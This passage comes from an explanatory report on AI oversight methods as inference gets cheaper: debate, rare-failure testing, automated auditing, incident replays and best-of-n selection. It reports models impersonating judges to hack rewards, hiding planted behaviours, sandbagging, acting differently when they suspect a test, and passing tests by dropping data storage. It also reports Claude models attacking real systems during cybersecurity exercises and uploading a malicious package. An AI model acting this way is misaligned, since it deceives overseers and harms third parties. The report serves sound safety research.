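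*When Order Matters* (2026) had three models discuss 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science exam. Here too, most of the improvement came early, by the fourth round. If each turn is 1,000 tokens and every speaker rereads the whole discussion, going from four rounds to ten multiplies the number of tokens read by 6.6.

A fair test of debate also has to give the alternative the same inference budget. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) did this with 23 small models. A three-round debate between three copies of a model beat a single answer by 3 to 7 percentage points on three of the four tasks. But taking the most common of nine independent answers did just as well as debate on three tasks and 2.3 points better on the fourth. The debates did correct errors, mostly in the first exchange.

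*Think More or Read More?* (2026) found a similar result when it gave each method the same number of tokens. With budgets from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens, debate and majority voting scored within 0.7 points of each other. Both beat one long chain of reasoning, by 0.2 to 9.9 points depending on the model and task. This suggests that the benefit came from making several attempts rather than from the discussion.

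Other comparisons are less favourable to debate. *PACE* (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Tran and Kiela that gave debates and single models the same number of thinking tokens. Debate was 7.7 points ahead at 100 tokens, a budget so small that it cut both methods' reasoning short. The single model was 1.2 points ahead at 500 tokens, and 2.3 to 3.5 points ahead between 1,000 and 10,000.

In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a Qwen model debated for three rounds and got 60.7% right on a hard general-knowledge test, using 17,401 tokens. A single copy told to work carefully and check its answer got 66.7% right using 619 tokens. On hard arithmetic problems, debate got 58.8% right, while the careful single copy got only 43.5%. But copies that revised their answers separately for three rounds got 61.0% right with less than a third of the tokens that debate used.

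*MADIAVE* (2025) is one exception. It had models infer product details that a listing only implied. Two agents debating for five rounds did better than a majority vote over ten separate answers, particularly when the clues were hard to interpret. Discussion may help more when one agent can point out a clue that the other overlooked.

### When the judge is much weaker than the debaters

Debate is meant for cases where the judge is less capable than the models it supervises. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on this gap. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used in chess. In chess, a player rated 400 points below their opponent would expect to score about one point in eleven.

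| Oversight game | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did best by a wide margin, but it still failed about half the time. Success rates fell when the models under oversight were stronger. The figures in the table are for a chain that Engels and colleagues studied, in which trusted models oversee somewhat stronger ones, which then oversee the next generation. The figures therefore already include the benefit of choosing smaller steps.

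Extra rounds may help a weak judge more than a normal one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, weakened a judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Letting the first model rebut the critic then improved the results and nearly made up for the judge's weakness, but it gave no advantage with the normal judge.

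A less adversarial format can also help. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse. These results come from one pair of models, so they don't establish which format is better in general.

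### One debate, or millions of them in training

The resources needed to debate a finished piece of work are separate from those needed to train a model through debate. In the original proposal, developers use debates only in training, and the trained model then answers without debating, so using it takes no extra compute. In doubly-efficient debate, the models continue to debate when people use them, but without human judges.

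The best evidence so far on training comes from Kenton and colleagues, who trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge rewarded solutions it believed were correct. In the debate version, a critic trained alongside the model argued against each solution before the judge decided.

Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or the critic, and its rewards rose while its accuracy declined. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and held up as training continued. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on the true answers.

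Experiments that only score finished answers don't show this benefit. A critic may add little to one verdict but still prevent the model from learning a trick that would fool the judge thousands of times. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had earlier also found that training debaters to win made judges more accurate when the judges couldn't see the source text.

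However, longer arguments were harmful. When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the critic's length, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. The longer critiques would not have been useful to this judge even if tokens were free. The researchers solved the problem by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors in detail.

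Adding a critic raises the cost per training example only modestly. Kenton and colleagues asked the judge for eight verdicts on each attempt. If the solution, the critique and each verdict use 5,000 tokens, one attempt costs five cents and a million cost $50,000, of which the critique accounts for $5,000. These figures exclude the cost of updating the model, and debate also needed more training steps to reach its best accuracy.

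Judging those million debates at five minutes each would take a person about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested training models to predict human verdicts, with people judging only some of the debates. This makes training practical, but the debaters can learn to exploit errors in the models' predictions.

Nobody has yet made prover-estimator debate work in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried it on reading-comprehension questions with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the smallest version, and the prover hardly changed. The largest model took four days to complete 120 training steps.

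Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, but they don't think it refutes the theory. The models may have been too weak, since they often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original question. Cheaper computation would allow a much better test with larger models.

### What cheaper tokens would change

A company could have a critic read each transcript in the reference workload and write a short critique, which a judge would read along with the transcript. This would cost about 20 cents a transcript, or $200,000 a day. A ten-turn debate in which each speaker rereads the transcript before every turn would cost about $1.15, which is more than the agent's own work cost. If the company held debates only on the 2% of transcripts that a cheap monitor flagged, it would pay about $23,000 a day, compared with $4,000 for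 single critiques of the same transcripts.

If prices fell 13-fold, debating every transcript for ten turns would cost roughly $89,000 a day. Cost would no longer be much of an obstacle, but most of the evidence suggests that the later turns would add little. The company would probably do better to spend the money on a stronger judge, or on letting the judge run the code and look up disputed facts.

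Price matters more for arguments that the debaters write out in full. The cost grows in proportion to the length, so each price cut lets the company check longer arguments if the model looking for flaws can recognise them. Still longer arguments face a theoretical limit. If a single hidden error can change the conclusion, no existing protocol can reliably find it without checking most of the argument.

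In the short debates that companies could afford today, the quality of the judge limits the verdicts more than anything else. The best results come from mathematics, code and puzzles, where researchers can measure the judge's mistakes against known answers. It is much harder to judge whether an agent meant to deceive its operators, and nobody has shown that a critic helps as much there.

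## Can automated testing find failures that occur once in a million uses?

Monitors, critics and judges check work an AI has already done, but developers would rather find failures before they release a model. Cheap inference lets them run millions of tests. For short conversations, tests costing tens of thousands of dollars can rule out a one-in-a-million failure, if they resemble real use. For long agent runs, the same assurance costs millions of dollars, and testers do much better when they already know what kind of situation to look for.

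### How many tests does it take?

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance that *N* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *N* gives

number of clean tests ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

A developer who wants to be 95% confident that a failure is rarer than 1 in *n* needs about 3*n* tests without a failure. For one in a million, that is 3 million tests. If each test uses 10,000 tokens at $1 per million tokens, it costs one cent, and the whole set costs $30,000.

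Agent runs cost far more. In the reference workload, a run costs $1 and reading its transcript costs another ten cents.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Short tests at 1 cent | Agent runs at $1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $3,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $330,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30,000 | $3.3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $30 million | $3.3 billion |

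If token prices fall 13-fold, the same budget can rule out failures that are 13 times rarer. But a company that runs more agents also needs its failures to be rarer. At a million runs a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day. To be 95% confident of averaging less than one failure a year, the company would need about 1.1 billion test runs without a failure. That is three times as many runs as its agents do in a year of real work, and the ratio is the same at any token price.

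These figures assume perfect grading. If an AI grader catches only 80% of failures, the developer needs 3.75 million clean tests instead of 3 million. If the grader also wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless tests, people will have to review 1,500 false alarms for every 3 million tests.

The calculation also assumes that the tests contain the same mix of situations as real use. If an agent deletes the wrong files only when two sets of instructions contradict each other, even a billion passed tests without contradictory instructions would be no evidence about this failure.

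Monitoring real use avoids that problem. If accurate monitors read three days of the reference workload and found nothing, the company would have the same assurance as from 3 million test runs, for $300,000 instead of $3.3 million. However, any failure the monitors found would already have happened.

### Forecasting from a small sample

A test that finds no failures gives little information about how rare failures are. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton pointed out that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because both almost always give zero failures. They called the task of efficiently estimating such probabilities "low probability estimation" and studied a simple version, in which the rare event is the model outputting a particular next token.

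Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to broader kinds of behaviour in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured each prompt's "elicitation probability", meaning how likely it was to cause a failure, instead of recording only whether it caused one. Two prompts may both look safe in testing even if one fails once in 10,000 tries and the other once in a billion.

They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

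−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*a*)

The constants *c* and *a* come from fitting a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-10⁶ chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would fail about once in 460 tries, the riskiest in 100,000 once in 60, and the riskiest in a million once in 15.

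To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for help with making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that accurate 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

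The researchers also forecast how likely Claude was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what an agent does.

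The method needs little compute when a developer can specify the exact output to look for, because the developer can then calculate that output's probability from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. But a model can word a harmful answer in many ways, so for a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in all. A million agent runs at $1.10 each would cost $1.1 million. And if none of the tested prompts ever triggers the behaviour, the developer has no data to extrapolate from.

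The forecasts covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. They relied on the assumption that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers change their prompts when old ones stop working, so the forecasts are more trustworthy for accidental failures than for attacks.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a more precise way to measure the probability of a single rare event, which could improve the inputs to such forecasts. Methods for rare events often work in stages. If an event requires passing six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, a tester can estimate each probability from a few hundred samples and multiply the results to get one in a million. This is hard to do with text, which can't change by small amounts, so the paper's method searches the model's activations instead.

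### Choosing what to evaluate

A company with many real conversations can save money by choosing which ones to examine. OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and a logistic classifier scores them using the same kind of formula as a linear probe. The word "recursively" suggests that the reasoning model's verdicts in one round help train the classifier for the next.

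Suppose that ten of 10 million conversations contain a failure, and that a strong model can read each conversation for one cent. Reading at random would cost about $10,000 per failure found. If a classifier ranked eight of the ten failures in the top 0.1% of conversations, reading those 10,000 would find all eight for $100.

This is a good way to find examples, but it won't give a reliable count unless the company also samples the remaining conversations. If it reads one in 1,000 of them, each failure it finds there should count as 1,000. Such a sample would usually miss both remaining failures, which may well be unfamiliar kinds that the classifier had no examples of. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Pinterest, where the team wants to measure the share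 of views that go to posts that break a given rule. Such posts are rare and human labels are expensive, so the team uses machine learning to choose the sample and a language model to label it.

Generating new examples of a rare failure is harder than finding existing ones. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested ways of making a model produce its occasional failures more often, with the same variety and realism. No method was both efficient and faithful, even though the target behaviours were simple text patterns that a program could recognise. No earlier training method beat the baseline of collecting real examples by brute force and training a copy of the model on them. At one cent per test, each real example of a one-in-a-million failure would cost about $10,000, so collecting 1,000 would cost about $10 million.

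### AI investigators

A developer can have an AI search for inputs that make a model misbehave, instead of sampling at random. Perez and colleagues introduced an early version of this automated red-teaming in 2022, using one model to write prompts designed to make another misbehave. The model doing the searching can be a cheap one that tries many prompts or an expensive one that tries fewer, better ones. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between the two and were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. When the choice changed the result more than a hundredfold, they were right 79% of the time.

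Newer automated investigators test models over whole conversations. Petri, which Anthropic released publicly, takes short descriptions of scenarios, plays them out with the target model, and scores the transcripts for worrying behaviour. Anthropic uses a more elaborate internal version before each release. Anthropic's Bloom tool generates many scenarios to measure how often a single chosen behaviour appears. This makes Bloom more useful for measuring a problem already described, while Petri is more useful for finding problems.

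In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an automated investigator could identify a model's hidden behaviour. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and to avoid admitting it. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

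| Tools given to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a second model that writes varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Petri's overall score combines very different results for different behaviors. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to Petri's standard scenarios, which mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. A developer could write other scenarios, but these would cover only situations the developer had thought of.

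The best tool's success also depended on how the researchers had created the hidden behaviour. Its success rate reached 86.6% on one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour. It lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. Real misbehaviour might resemble either group or neither.

Each investigation ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens, which would cost 2.5 cents at $1 per million. The target's replies and other tool outputs cost extra, but running more investigations would still be cheap. If the investigations were independent, ten of them would have a 95% chance of finding a behaviour that a single one finds 17 times in 64. They would also produce 100 guesses, most of them wrong, but a developer can test each guess on 50 new scenarios for about 50 cents, at one cent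 per scenario.

However, these results provide little evidence about one-in-a-million failures. Some of the hidden behaviours appeared in many ordinary replies, and researchers had deliberately planted all of them.

The AI research lab Transluce wants to train a model for this work. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training it on a large number of experiments on another model, so that it learns to predict that model's behavior. A person would ask a question in plain language, and the system would turn it into a short program that tests for the answer. To look for sandbagging, for example, the program would give the model 20 tasks with a note saying it is being evaluated and the same 20 without the note, then compare the quality of the answers. The system would search for kinds of task where the gap in quality is large.

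At 10,000 tokens for each of the 40 answers and 40 gradings, that check would cost 80 cents. The hard part is choosing which of millions of possible tasks to check, and a model that predicts the results well could narrow the search a lot. Steinhardt argues that the training data for such a model can never be wrong, because running the program gives the true result. But the program can be a bad test of the original question. In this check, a small model grades the answers, so its grading errors would be part of the "true" result.

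### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. After the model's release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

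The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half. OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in seven. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But over all 20 categories, the replays did no better than assuming the new model would behave like the last one, because many rates had barely changed.

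The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the replay system and the real one, such as how the model's tools responded. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

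The team expected to detect new misbehaviour down to a rate of about 0.003%, or 30 cases in a million. By the 3*n* rule, that takes about 100,000 clean conversations, which would cost $1,000 at one cent each. OpenAI has the money and the traffic to go down to one in a million, but outside auditors usually lack such data. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still useful predictions. The method also suits chat better than agents, because it replays only one reply and an agent's mistakes can build up over hundreds of actions.

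### Replaying an incident

Developers can rerun a serious failure to find out how likely it was. Anthropic did this in its September 2026 assessment of the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after editing what it had seen, and had an AI grader record what the model did next. In replays that lasted several turns, another Claude model simulated the outside systems.

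The internal research model had stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, which was reassuring but probably lucky. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

Editing the transcripts helped identify what would have stopped each model. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package. When it was given stronger signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. For Opus 4.7, proof that the target was a real company made little difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced how often it engaged with the target from 69% to 23%.

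This kind of test costs little. At $1 per replay, the price of a full run in the reference workload, 400 replays would cost $400 and measure a rate to within about five percentage points. Repeating the original runs in full would cost much more because they lasted 10 to 34 hours.

Replays are also an efficient way to study failures that happen only in rare situations, because

failure rate = how often the situation arises × how often the model fails in it

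Suppose a configuration mistake gives one run in 100,000 access to the internet, and the model then does serious harm 30% of the time. The overall rate is three in a million, so random testing would take about 330,000 runs to find one case. A few dozen replays of the situation would be enough to show that the model is dangerous in it, but testers can only replay it if they know it can arise.

Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, because it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave some signs of being real and others of being simulated, and that had no solution within the permitted scope. After the incidents, it built simulated versions of that situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

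Results from one incident don't always carry over to another. Opus 5 declined to take the next harmful step in every replay of the Mythos 5 incident, but in almost no replays of the internal research model's attack. Both sets of replays put another model's earlier actions into Opus 5's record, which may have influenced what it did.

### When the model recognises a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, so even a perfect sample of test results can be misleading. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of alignment tests. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right about that, it is hard to infer real-world behavior from the 30% rate.

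*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, even though one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is testing them.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence may bypass a restriction it would respect in real use.

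A flawed test can exaggerate or understate a danger, and repeating it won't correct the error. Replaying real conversations seems to help. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected they were being tested about as often in replays as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. For agents, though, a realistic test needs convincing files, websites and coworkers, which take work to build even when tokens are cheap.

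### Searching and fixing

No budget can cover every possible input. If a failure occurs only with one combination of 20 yes-or-no details, there are about a million combinations to test, and trying each one once costs about $10,000 at one cent a test. With 40 details there are about a trillion combinations, which would cost $11 billion. If tests became a hundred times cheaper, the same budget would cover only six or seven more details. An investigator that learns from near misses can skip most of the combinations, but only if some combinations produce near misses it can detect.

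Real use therefore keeps revealing failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods, which failed in new ways when staff began using it. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. The company now measures alignment with fixed tests, monitoring, replays and adversarial audits, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026).

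Each fix also changes the model, so earlier clean results no longer strictly apply. Repeating 3 million short tests after each of 20 fixes would cost $600,000. Retesting once after all 20 fixes would cost only $30,000, but the developer would find it harder to work out which fix had caused any new failure.

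## Does generating many answers and keeping the best one make the output safer?

Without changing a model, developers can have it answer each question many times and use only an answer that passes a check. Cheap inference makes this practical, and the output is reliable if the check is nearly perfect. With an ordinary check, extra answers soon stop helping and can even make the output worse, because a longer search is more likely to turn up a wrong answer that looks right.

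### Finding a right answer and recognising it

In best-of-n, a model generates *n* answers and a verifier or scoring model picks one. The verifier may be a set of tests, a proof checker or another model. If the verifier can only accept or reject answers, the developer can stop generating them once it accepts one.

If each answer has a chance *p* of being right, and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of them is right is

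1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that is right 10% of the time produces at least one right answer in 65% of batches of ten and 99.5% of batches of 50. Fifty attempts cost $55 at the reference workload's prices of $1 per run and ten cents per check, and would cost about $4 if prices fell 13-fold.

But the verifier still has to pick out the right answer. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are right and 900 are wrong, so it accepts 95 right answers and 45 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right only 68% of the time, and another 1,000 answers would split in the same proportion. In general,

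share of accepted answers that are right = *p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *a* is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so making more attempts can't raise the result.

More attempts make the developer more likely to get an answer, whether right or wrong. One attempt produces a right answer that the verifier accepts 9.5% of the time, a wrong answer that it accepts 4.5% of the time, and no accepted answer the other 86%. With unlimited attempts, the verifier eventually accepts an answer, which is wrong 32% of the time. If the answer is a change to a live database, making no change is usually harmless, so unlimited attempts make a bad outcome about seven times as likely.

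The table shows the highest accuracy that resampling can reach with verifiers of different strictness, all of which accept 95% of right answers.

| Share of answers that are right | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |

Harder tasks need stricter verifiers. A developer can make one by combining two weak verifiers and keeping only the answers that both accept. If their mistakes are unrelated, two verifiers like the one in the example raise the ceiling from 68% to almost 98%. Getting an accepted answer then takes about 11 attempts on average instead of seven, which is easy to afford with cheaper tokens. But the ceiling is only 80% if the second verifier accepts half of the wrong answers that the first one accepted, and AI judges often make the same mistakes.

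### What happens when tests are the verifier

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for computer code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first released as "Inference Scaling fLaws". They had models write at least 50 solutions to each short programming task in two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The verifier was the benchmarks' own unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. A much larger set of hidden tests then showed which accepted solutions worked.

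In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Accepted solutions from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For several models, even the accepted solutions were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so these models could not have matched GPT-4o however many solutions they sampled. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, which suggests that writing better tests would have helped more than sampling more solutions.

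Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, even though later attempts at a task are no worse than earlier ones. This happens because models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong.

For example, suppose that half the tasks are easy, with an 80% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. The verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. A right answer scores 1 point, giving no answer scores 0, and inference is free.

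| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average score if a wrong answer costs 1 | If it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 3.0% | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 48.6% | 5.4% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 50.5% | 7.6% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 53.2% | 19.7% | 0.34 | −0.26 |
| Unlimited | 57.8% | 42.2% | 0.16 | −1.11 |

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should stop after one attempt, even if tokens are free. Stroebl and colleagues found much the same in their data. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, and when wrong answers did more harm, it could be zero. The results varied between models. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong answers rose slowly with more attempts, so many more were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm.

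Current models would solve most of these tasks at the first attempt, so the measured numbers of attempts no longer apply, but the same thing should happen on any mixture of easy and hard tasks. The number of attempts also helps identify answers that are likely to be wrong. In the example, if the first accepted answer comes on the tenth attempt, the task is almost certainly hard and the answer is wrong 83% of the time. A company could send such answers to a person or a stronger verifier instead of using them.

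An answer can also pass every test by dropping something the tests don't check. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. If the company had generated 100 versions and kept the fastest one that passed the tests, it would have kept this one.

### Choosing by score

Many answers, such as summaries and advice, can't be checked with a test. Developers can instead train a reward model to predict how much people would like each answer, then keep the one with the highest score. The reward model also makes mistakes, and choosing the highest score out of many favours answers that it overrates.

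Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful but gets the highest possible score. The chance that a developer gets at least one such answer is about 1% when generating ten answers, 9.5% with 100, 63% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000. The model still gives the harmful answer only once in 1,000 tries, but best-of-n selects it when it appears, so with 1,000 or more answers it becomes the usual output.

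Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, called this effect over-optimisation and measured it. Getting enough human ratings would have been impractical, so they used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels, used those to choose answers, and checked the chosen answers against the gold standard. For best-of-n, the true quality followed the curve

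quality = *d* × (α − β × *d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

Here *d* measures how much the chosen answers differ from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. As *d* grows, quality rises until *d* = α/(2β), then falls.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality is 0.83 with ten answers and peaks at 1.00 with about 150. It then drops to 0.95 with 1,000 answers, 0.81 with 10,000 and 0.38 with a million. A developer who generated 10,000 answers would therefore get a slightly worse result than one who generated ten. The reward model's score would keep rising, so the developer would need another measure to notice the decline.

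It's hard to calculate the best *n* in advance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how α and β change with the amount of training data. A developer can instead have people grade a sample of the chosen answers at several values of *n* and stop where the grades begin to fall. This uses few tokens but a fair amount of human time.

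### A more cautious way to choose

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model can get worse once *n* passes a threshold. They also proved a limit that applies to every selection method. In the worst case, the chosen answer falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ × √(*C* × ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers, and *C* measures how rarely the model produces the ideal answers. If the model produces the ideal answer once in 100 tries, *C* is 100. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can be 0.25, however much computation the developer uses. A more accurate reward model or a model that produces good answers more often reduces the shortfall.

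Huang and colleagues proposed a method that comes close to this limit and doesn't get worse as *n* grows. Best-of-n always takes the top-scoring answer. Their method also favours higher-scoring answers, but limits how much more often it can pick an answer than the model would normally produce it. In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as *n* grew, while the accuracy of their method levelled off.

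In a simplified version, an answer's chance of being chosen is proportional to how far its score is above a cutoff. Suppose the harmful one-in-1,000 answer scores 10, all the others score 5, and the cutoff is 4. The harmful answer is six times as likely to be chosen as each of the others, so it is chosen about 0.6% of the time instead of almost always.

The drawback is that an excellent one-in-1,000 answer with a score of 10 would also be chosen only 0.6% of the time, because the reward model gives it the same score as the bad one. Developers also have to decide how cautious to make the method. Losing some rare excellent answers may be worthwhile for a company that wants to avoid rare disasters, but a company searching for a new drug or a mathematical proof needs those answers, and only a better verifier will help.

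### Does checking code cost less than writing it?

Best-of-n is most attractive when checking an answer takes much less computation than producing it. OpenAI studied this for its code reviewer, a model that looks for bugs in proposed software changes. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025).

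Researchers gave the reviewer different amounts of computation and counted how many known serious bugs it found. It found a large share of them even with a small fraction of the tokens that the code's author had used, and more computation mainly reduced false alarms. It makes sense that the reviewer needed so few tokens, because one example may be enough to show that a change is wrong, while writing a correct change can require a broad search.

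However, an earlier version of the reviewer had found all of these known bugs, and people had confirmed them, so the test can't show how many bugs both versions miss. When the budget was small, performance also dropped faster on AI-written code, which companies most need to check, than on code written by people.

The same model writes and reviews code at OpenAI, so the reviewer may miss the same problems as the writer. To check for this, Trębacz and colleagues compared how often authors changed their code after a review comment. They did so for 46% of comments on changes written entirely by AI and 53% of comments on changes written by people. The team concluded that oversight was not getting meaningfully weaker. But these figures cover only the problems the reviewer raised, so they are weak evidence about the ones it missed.

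Trębacz and colleagues deliberately had the reviewer miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that is slow or often wrong. They wanted each comment to have a high value of

chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A comment on a typo that saves three minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. This calculation depends mostly on developers' time, so cheaper tokens barely change which comments are worth making.

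The reviewer that is most useful to people may be a poor verifier for best-of-n. Suppose half of a model's proposed changes are good. A strict reviewer that accepts 95% of good changes and 5% of bad ones limits the share of selected changes that are good to 95%, while a lenient one that accepts 99% of good changes and 30% of bad ones limits it to 77%. OpenAI similarly uses separate verifiers for training and for human use. A training verifier can be oversensitive because no person has to read its false alarms, and it can use extra information about what the task required.

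Giving the reviewer access to the whole codebase and letting it run code made it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Generating more candidate changes can't make the reviewer more accurate.

### A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer

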